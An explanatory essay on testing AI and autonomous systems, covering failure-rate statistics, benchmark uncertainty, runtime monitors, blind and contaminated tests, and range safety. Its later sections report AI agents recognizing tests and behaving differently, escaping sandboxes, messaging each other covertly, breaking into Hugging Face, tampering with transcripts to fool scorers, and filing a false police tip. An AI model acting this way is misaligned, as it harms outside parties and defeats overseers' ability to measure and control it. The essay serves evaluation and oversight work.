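When a system passes all *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1 percent. The email agent that ignored all 100 hidden commands has a limit of 3 percent, so if strangers send it 1,000 such commands, it might obey as many as 30. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 475 trials to claim a limit of 1 percent.

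To support a claim that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular service. With a billion uses a day, it would mean 1,000 failures a day. A claim of at most one failure a day would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

The service would reach 3 billion uses in three days, so trials are plentiful after release. But by then the failures have reached users, and somebody has to recognize them. That is harder than recognizing a car crash, because a wrong drug dose in a chat looks much like a right one.

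### Driving to a proof

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to deaths involving driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, a driverless fleet must cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

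A car twice as safe as a human driver could easily fail this test. It would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and its chance of causing none is only about 22 percent. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive when some failures occur.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
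| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers really is safer, with an 80 percent chance that the test succeeds | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

For a car that is only 5 percent safer, the last figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes, since the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and recommended adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies.

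Waiting for proof also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released early might improve faster and so save more lives overall, but that a crash caused by immature technology could turn the public against the whole industry.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. After its cars had covered their first million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) presented three kinds of evidence: the road results, which included two collisions of the kind people report to the police; reconstructions of fatal crashes; and collision-avoidance tests. In a reconstruction, engineers recreate a real crash in a simulator and replace one of the drivers with their own software. In a collision-avoidance test, on a track or in a simulator, the car meets a situation that will end in a crash unless it reacts. These methods let a developer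 study more emergencies in a week than a fleet would meet in years, but the developer must also assume that the simulator and the chosen emergencies resemble the road.

There is now enough road data to compare driverless cars with human drivers on serious crashes. Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower. The published rates imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three is a small count, so Waymo may have been lucky, but even if its long-run average for that distance is closer to nine, the difference from 58 is far too large to be chance.

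The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not answer the question they asked. The comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. It also leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where Waymo drives, so the benchmark is no longer 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The software also changed over the several years in which the miles were driven, whereas the formula applies to a system that stays the same.

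The company collected and analyzed these figures itself, though from crash reports that federal regulators require and publish. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, checked the comparison using its own method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

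All this evidence came after the decision to put the cars on the road. Waymo (2026) describes a formal pre-deployment safety review, and the company relies on an assurance case to decide whether to deploy. Waymo expanded from one million miles to 271 million as the record grew.

### Choosing the sample before the test

Military testers can seldom run hundreds of trials, because each one may use up a missile or a day on a test range. They plan small tests with design of experiments, the branch of statistics that combinatorial testing extends. The team decides in advance what to measure, which conditions to vary, how many runs to make and how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept.

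Suppose the Army would accept an uncrewed truck that completes its route 95 percent of the time but not one that completes it only 80 percent of the time. If the team makes 40 runs and allows up to four failures, the bad truck has a 7.6 percent chance of passing and the good one has a 4.8 percent chance of failing. With ten runs and one failure allowed, the bad truck would pass 38 percent of the time. The team can calculate these chances in advance, so the commander can see that the cheaper test is not worth much before anyone spends money on it.

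The team then divides the 40 runs among the conditions it cares about. Three factors with two values each, such as day or night, dry or wet ground, and open or wooded country, give eight combinations, with five runs for each. The team can use the same 40 runs to compare 20 day runs with 20 night runs, 20 dry with 20 wet, and 20 open with 20 wooded. It can also notice if the truck gets lost only in the woods at night. The team runs the combinations in random order because, if the night runs all came late in the week, the effect of a worn tire could look like an effect of darkness.

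Fixing the plan first also keeps a team from checking the results every evening and stopping when they look good, which would pass more bad trucks than the calculation predicts. The same problem arises when an evaluator tries several prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score.

Design of experiments gets more information out of each run, but the rule of three still applies. Forty runs without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 7 percent. That may be enough when a failure means the truck has to turn back and try again, but forty runs cannot show that the truck runs over a soldier less than once in a million trips.

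### Margins of error on a benchmark

Language-model evaluators usually start with however many questions the benchmark contains and report the share the model got right. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analyzing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance and misestimate the uncertainty.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tried to repair this. Their report, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind. For *n* questions with *k* tries at each, the uncertainty about generalized accuracy has two parts:

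(standard error)² ≈ *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* · *k*)

*B* measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question, and *W* measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Only *W* matters for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

A model that always gets 140 of 200 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time has an expected score of 75 percent. With one try at each question, the margin of error is about 2 points for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these 200 questions) and 6 points for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions). Ten tries shrink the first margin to 0.7 points but the second only to 5.6, because more tries don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having too few questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions,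 and NIST found pairs of models like this.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, an established method in other fields. In its simplest form, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

*P* is the chance of a right answer. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability directly but treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population of questions. It was applied to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). It gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires further assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

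The analysis also found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. Average scores hid a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of penguins and one about faulty logic. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on both, but on the penguin task their results were more consistent on any given question and varied more between questions. A developer can look up the penguin questions that cause trouble, but has less to repair when failures are scattered at random.

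NIST had issued a broader draft in January, AI 800-2, with voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough questions by doing a power analysis. This calculates the chance that a test of a given size will detect a real difference.

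This is the calculation behind the Army's 40 runs. An evaluator needs about 1,140 questions per model to distinguish a model that scores 96 percent from one that scores 98, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The number is usually lower if both models answer the same questions. The network's advice covers the easier part of frontier evaluation, because it leaves agents, attacks on safeguards and models' tendency to misbehave for other guidance.

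### Right once or right every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a system is dependable on a particular task. Suppose two agents each complete 70 percent of their tasks, but one always fails the same three in ten, while the other has a 70 percent chance of completing any task. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 70 percent of tasks, and the second on only about 17 percent. A manager could use the first agent by not assigning it the tasks it fails, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

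Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make this kind of reliability a separate goal of evaluation. It summarizes research by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who took their framework from standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control. They measured four things:

- consistency, whether an agent does the same thing when the conditions are the same
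- robustness, whether it copes with a reworded request or a failing tool
- predictability, whether it can tell which tasks it will get wrong
- safety, how much harm its failures do

One study applied 12 measures to 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with real faults, such as an unresponsive tool, but had trouble when a request was reworded. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right.

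The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. The answer keys also contained errors, so some agents were counted as overconfident when they were confident and right. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Still, their study is the clearest case of evaluators borrowing reliability measures directly from older engineering.

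Newer models have the same weakness on much easier work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 percent right. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, with the best at 92.4. They solved at least one question in every family when they were allowed several tries and credited for any success, so they had the ability to answer each kind of question.

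Some of the fall in consistency scores is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time and 16 in a row only 61 percent. A consistency score depends on how many answers must all be right, so readers need that number as well as the score.

The questions are also harder for the models than everyday use would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The 14 percent shortfall therefore does not measure how often users meet mistakes. The exam is more useful for identifying where the models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

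Even if the model had answered all 544 separate questions without a failure, the rule of three would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was no higher than about 0.6 percent. Repeating the questions would have added more trials without testing the model on anything new.

### When one failure brings others

The 3/*n* limit comes from multiplying the chance of passing by itself *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Both conditions are doubtful for a language model.

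Attackers keep trying until a prompt works. Suppose the model has a 99.9 percent chance of resisting any one attempt. Someone who tries 1,000 different prompts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If that person then reuses the successful prompt, the failure rate is close to 100 percent, even though the model has not changed and the earlier tests were accurate.

Copies of one model are not separate trials either. An evaluator who sends 300 prompts ten times each has 3,000 clean results and might claim a limit of 0.1 percent. But if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the evaluator has learned little more than 300 results would show, and the limit is about 1 percent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

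*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of tries at each prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tries are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.55 percent.

Shared faults also affect what a failure rate means after release, because many failures can happen at once. A thousand cars running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand human drivers would rarely do. If a system is used a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean 1,000 failures every day, or none for a year and then 365,000 on the day of a bad update.

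A company also can't count on copies of a model to check one another, because identical copies may well miss the same dangerous command. If three copies each miss a command once in 1,000 times, all three would miss it together once in a billion times only if their errors were independent. Engineers who build backups try to avoid shared failures by having different teams develop different designs. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this improves reliability, but they warn that it is very hard to say by how much, because we can't assume the failures are independent.

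### A simple guard around a complex system

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft software long before driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a typical target for a critical system is a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. Aircraft engineers instead rely on knowing in detail how the software works.

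When engineers cannot understand or test a complex component well enough, they can use runtime assurance, in which a simple, thoroughly verified program monitors the component while it runs and intervenes before it does harm. This suits tasks where good answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must never cross an airport fence:

1. Engineers define a safe region, in this case the near side of the fence.
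2. They work out when the drone must start braking to stay there. At 10 meters per second, with braking at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 10 meters to stop. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds 2 meters.
3. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed many times a second. If a drone at that speed comes within 12 meters of the fence, the monitor takes control away from the network.
4. A simple backup controller stops the drone.

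The engineers have to verify the sensors, the braking figures and a short program. They don't need to know why the network headed for the fence. Nuclear engineers use the same idea when they monitor a reactor's pressure, temperature and flows from outside instead of modeling everything in its core. A guard can fail too, so engineers may add another layer of protection behind it.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the company and national safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The one exception they named was Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal to check an AI system's behavior against a formal safety specification and a model of the world.

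Developers of language-model agents use monitors, and some of their controls closely resemble the older design. An ordinary program can refuse any payment above $100 or block every website outside an approved list, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Doshi and colleagues proposed a rule checker of this kind for a calendar agent.

These controls work when the dangerous act has a simple outward sign. No gauge measures whether an email is manipulative or whether a change to a program hides a flaw, so developers often use a second language model to check the agent's work and flag anything suspicious. That monitor is about as complex as the agent, and it may miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both come from the same company. Unlike a reactor's pressure gauge, the monitor can also be misled by text in the agent's output, whether that text is there by design or because a stranger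 planted it in a web page.

Intervening is also harder. A drone can hover, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable. A monitor that reads the record an hour later can only report what has already happened. Developers can reduce the damage by making actions reversible or requiring approval for risky ones.

A company that relies on a language model as a monitor also has to test it. If the company plants 300 dangerous actions and the monitor catches every one, the monitor may still miss up to 1 percent of similar actions. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for kinds of attack it didn't include.

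## Are the tests blind, realistic and safely contained?

A clean test record is weak evidence if the developers practiced on the test. A robotics team that has driven a course ten times can adjust its software to every ditch on it, and the robot may still get stuck somewhere new. In the early 2000s, DARPA designed the off-road trials of its PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) program to rule out such practice. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes the program's six experiments.

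A group independent of the developers ran the trials, so the developers could not pick an easy day or discard a bad run afterward. They learned little about the courses beforehand and could not rehearse on them, so they could not tune the software to a particular slope. The operators, who could send the robot instructions over a data link, did not see a course until testing had finished. An operator who had walked the course might have steered the robot from memory around a ditch that its sensors had missed, which would have made the robot look more capable than it was.

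The robots made 296 runs, covering 130 kilometers in 110 hours. Over the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22. Data sent to the robots per kilometer fell by a factor of 46, which suggests they came to need much less help. By the end, the most reliable system typically crossed desert at 66 centimeters per second, about half walking pace, and drove itself for 90 percent of the distance. These figures are modest, and a demonstration on a familiar course would probably have produced better ones.

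When the courses are new each time, testers have trouble comparing one trial with the next, because a robot may improve simply because the ground got easier. DARPA's successor program, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), which began in 2004, had a remedy. Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007), in *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, explain how it worked. Each of eight teams received two robots of the same design. Every month the teams sent their software to DARPA, whose testers loaded it onto an identical robot and ran it on a course about 100 meters long. They changed the course each month so that nobody could memorize it. They also drove the course with a standard program left over from PerceptOR, and used its speed to correct for difficulty:

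score = (speed with the team's software) / (speed with the standard software on the same course)

Suppose a team's robot averages 0.8 meters per second in May and 0.6 in June, while the standard software averages 0.5 and then 0.3. The robot has slowed down, but its score, which is its speed divided by the standard software's, has risen from 1.6 to 2.0. To reach the program's second phase, a team had to beat the standard speed by 10 percent on two of the last three tests. All eight teams did, with scores between 1.2 and 2.2.

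DARPA gave the teams complete logs after each test, so each course became practice material after the test. In a companion program for a small four-legged robot that walked over manufactured boards of rough terrain, the testers likewise used each new board for a test before giving it to the teams. New boards were expensive, so the testers sometimes turned or tilted an old one to defeat any memorized sequence of steps. Jackel and colleagues ran these programs, so their favorable verdict is not independent, but other testers could adopt the rules without relying on that verdict.

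### Data that the developers never receive

Software that learns from data can memorize a test without anyone intending it to. The Pentagon's manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), therefore separates four kinds of dataset. Its rules suit systems such as one that picks out trucks in aerial photographs, but they do not cover chatbots because the manual excludes generative AI.

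| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it; testers may not use it to judge performance in the field | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust settings such as its learning speed | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model on the same examples | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in operation | No |

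"Validation" is a machine-learning term here and has nothing to do with checking a specification against the real need.

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three. It has to resemble the expected operation and include familiar, new and faulty kinds of input. If the truck-finder learned from desert photographs, the testers might add some taken in snow and some taken through a cracked lens. The military's test organizations withhold this set, and DoD expects it to become more comprehensive over time.

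Under these rules, the developers never see the independent test data, but the testers are entitled to the developers' training data, trained models and settings. The manual advises writing this access into the contract. With the training data, testers can check whether the test data overlaps with it and measure how much the two differ. Outside evaluators of a commercial language model seldom get its training data, so they usually can't do either.

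### Benchmarks in the training data

DARPA's speech competitions of the 1980s followed a similar rule by testing systems on held-out recordings. Researchers later began publishing whole benchmarks, often with the answers, so that anyone could repeat a test. Language models learn from enormous quantities of web text that can include these benchmarks, a problem evaluators call contamination.

Suppose a model can work out 60 percent of the answers on a benchmark by itself and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the questions. Its score is

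0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The extra eight points would disappear on new questions. A score can be inflated this way without anyone cheating, because a developer who removes exact copies of the questions from the training data may still leave in a translation or a forum thread that discusses them.

Even a private test can leak. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a private test with 200 questions, and each version would get 75 percent right in the long run. If their scores vary independently, the best will be about 81 percent by luck alone. The developer can then release that version and quote its inflated score without having seen any of the questions. LAGR's design dealt with both leaks, since the software went to the testers and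 the course changed every month.

In July, NIST (2026) returned to the method of the speech competitions with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organizations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, without giving developers the data, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. The first three involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and none of them checks whether a model would deceive a user or help an attacker. For tests of that kind, a sequestered dataset solves only part of the problem, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the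 test.

### When the system recognizes the test

In the best-known case of a machine detecting its own test, Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this in September 2015. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. The software monitored conditions such as steering, speed and air pressure, and switched the emissions controls fully on only when they matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

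People at Volkswagen had written the code that detected the tests, so investigators could look for that code and for whoever had ordered it. A language model may recognize a test without anyone having ordered or written such code, or trained it to do so, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what contrived situations look like. In the Petri scenario about fraud in a company's email, for example, all nine messages in the inbox concern the fraud, which would make a careful human reader suspicious too.

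Anthropic left out the full results of one test suite because the model being tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The suite gave the model opportunities for serious crimes, such as framing someone for a financial offense, and the model made these remarks in all three scenarios. Anthropic also expected that the model often noticed without mentioning it, and did not trust the results to represent real emergencies, according to a passage from the model's October 2025 system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The suite consisted of many similar variants of the three scenarios, a mistake that LAGR's testers avoided by not running the same course twice.

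In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reasoned about whether it was in a test and changed its behavior accordingly. As Upstox summarizes the report, the effect was "moderate", and the model generally behaved more safely when it suspected a test. To turn such a finding into an estimate of behavior in ordinary use, a tester needs to know how often the model recognizes the test and how much difference that makes:

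observed rate = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *u*

Here *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, *r* is its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and *u* is its rate in the others. Suppose the model recognizes the test in 80 percent of runs, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. The tester observes misbehavior in 2.8 percent of all runs. Users might see a rate close to 10 percent, because their requests are genuine.

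A tester can estimate *u* by keeping only the runs in which the model said nothing about a test, but the estimate may be wrong because, as Anthropic remarked, a model may recognize a test without saying so. Researchers can also make tests harder to recognize, as Anthropic tried to do in Petri 2.0, or look for evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. Anthropic argued that test awareness was not keeping it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internals and observed the model's behavior in pilot deployments.

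The pilot deployments correspond to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, but the comparison is less convincing for rare behavior. A gauge on an exhaust pipe gives a reading every second, while a model might have a real chance to frame someone only once in millions of conversations, and a monitor would have to notice it. Observing real use therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for the extreme cases that the Haiku suite was meant to cover.

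The PerceptOR rules only had to withhold information from people, because the robot could not detect that it was in a trial. Testers of language models must also keep the model from detecting the test, which requires situations as detailed as real ones. The easiest way to get that detail is to connect the test to the real world, but the model can then cause harm there.

### Keeping the test on the range

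Range safety is the rule that a test must not harm anyone or anything outside the test area. At a missile range, the work has four parts:

1. Before the test, reviewers ask what could go wrong and how far the damage could reach.
2. They set boundaries and clear people out of the danger area.
3. During the test, a safety officer watches the missile and can destroy it without asking the people who built it.
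4. After an accident or a near miss, the staff report it and find the cause before they test again.

As with the delivery drone and the airport fence, reaction time determines where the boundary has to be. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers 3 kilometers in the 10 seconds an officer might need to notice a fault and act. PerceptOR's emergency stops served the same purpose on a smaller scale, and the testers also used them as a score. On this subject, DoD's manual requires only that test plans take account of the range's own plans and of safety.

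In 2026, language-model evaluations harmed outsiders several times. In the largest case, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could break into computer systems. It had switched off their usual safeguards to see their full ability and ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software, and in July some agents got out through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

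OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway.

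The older rules apply most clearly to the weeks before the attack, which OpenAI described in its technical report on the incident. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity took the shared service offline. OpenAI's responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the evaluations on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

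A missile range would have stopped the test after the first boundary crossing. Its safety officer would not have needed to know why the missile had turned, and OpenAI's staff did not need to know why the agents acted as they did to halt the run on June 27. The restart on July 7 broke the fourth rule, because the leaders in charge of incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

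### Real websites and mistaken simulations

Anthropic's cases were smaller, and some required no cleverness from the model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page invited tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false one. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of it: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A hazard review would very likely have caught this. Testers who let a model fill in forms on random pages should ask what happens if a form belongs to the police or a hospital.

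Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified every agency involved.

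Earlier cybersecurity tests had led to more serious cases. In four of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had configured the test wrongly and the connection was real. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. Here, what the evaluators said had given Claude good reason to believe it was in a test.

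The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its test to the internet. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Live internet access was the institute's standard practice for such tests at the time, but the institute has since ended it. Because a government tester made the same kind of choice as the companies, commercial pressure alone cannot explain the weak containment.

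Anthropic also had trouble finding the break-ins. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and it found the fourth case, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. An evaluator may have to search for months to learn that an agent left its sandbox, whereas range staff usually know at once when a missile has left the range.

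### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their test boundaries and added faster ways to stop a test. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and several accounts of Anthropic's measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that intervenes while a test is running. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended live web access in internal evaluations, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers the pause in training.

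| Part of range safety | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Review before testing | Is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the test environments | Paused some training; reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier work |
| Boundary | No internet for high-risk tests except through a controlled, cached service; two separate layers of network isolation | No live web access in internal evaluations |
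| Authority to stop | Monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions; staff are to pause a test unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | A program blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Reporting | New severity levels, with named people to decide on a pause or a restart | Separate public reports on model behavior between releases |

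The most important change is that OpenAI's responders now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they had to find a reason to stop it. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI is assessing its own failure in hindsight, and future agents may leave fewer signs.

The missile officer's calculation also applies to the 30-minute limit. OpenAI aims to send an alert within half an hour of detecting something, and staff then have another half hour to decide. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, so a one-hour delay would have been short enough to stop that attack early, but it may be too long for faster agents. Anthropic's program acts almost immediately but can block only the attempts it detects.

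These changes don't require either company to report incidents in a common form. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Aviation and weapons testers are familiar with similar requests.

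### Rules that assumed an unthinking machine

Some of the older rules would not have been enough even if OpenAI had followed them. A malfunctioning missile does not look for gaps in the safety arrangements, but many of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July experiments were actively searching for a way around the rules. If each of 20,000 agents had only one chance in 10,000 of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it would be 86 percent. That agent could then tell the others. A boundary that is adequate for accidents may therefore be far too weak for a large group of agents, and designers should treat it as a defense against an intelligent opponent. Computer security has long worked that way, so the AI companies could have learned this from a field much closer to their own than missile testing.

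When agents share their methods with each other, their runs are not independent trials, which also undermines the statistics. Some of the July agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. The results then measure the group's performance, although the benchmark was designed to measure individual agents.

The agents could also tamper with the test records, which range engineers assume a missile will not do. At least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in altering those transcripts to fool the automated scorer. Agents had planted false entries, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. A missile range tracks a missile with radar on the ground as well as with instruments on board, and an evaluator can likewise keep a second record on a machine that the agents cannot reach.

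Realism and containment are the hardest to reconcile. Cutting off the live web protects outsiders such as the Philadelphia police department, but a model that finds most of the internet missing has another clue that it is being tested. Evaluators can replace real websites with recorded copies whose forms don't send anything, which would preserve much of the detail. When they test dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers, they can accept that the model knows it is in a test, because they mainly want to see the best it can do. Tests of honesty or restraint depend much more on the model believing that its actions have consequences. Missile ranges have no rule for this because missiles have no beliefs about whether a test is real.

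## Who runs the tests, and who can act on a bad result?

OpenAI's staff ran the July evaluations of the company's own models, received the alarms and decided to restart the tests. The Pentagon splits these jobs because the program office that develops a weapon wants it to succeed. A different command runs the operational test, DOT&E judges the results, and Congress reads the judgment. The Pentagon's leaders still decide whether to buy the weapon.

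### What the Pentagon's test office can block

The separation of testers from buyers is older than DOT&E. According to the National Academies, the deputy secretary of defense told each military service in the early 1970s to put an independent field command in charge of planning, running and evaluating its operational tests. These commands reported directly to the chief of their service, so an officer in charge of buying a missile could not order its testers to be lenient.

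DOT&E oversees these agencies under two sections of federal law. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lays down the path for a major weapon:

1. DOT&E's director approves the plan for the operational test in writing, including the projected funding. Nobody may start the test before that.
2. The director decides how many copies of the weapon the Pentagon must buy for testing.
3. The test takes place without the manufacturer's employees, except in jobs that they would also do in combat, such as repairs. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it.
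4. The director writes a report with two opinions: whether the test was adequate, and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
5. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense and, in exactly the same words, to the defense committees of Congress. The Secretary may attach comments.
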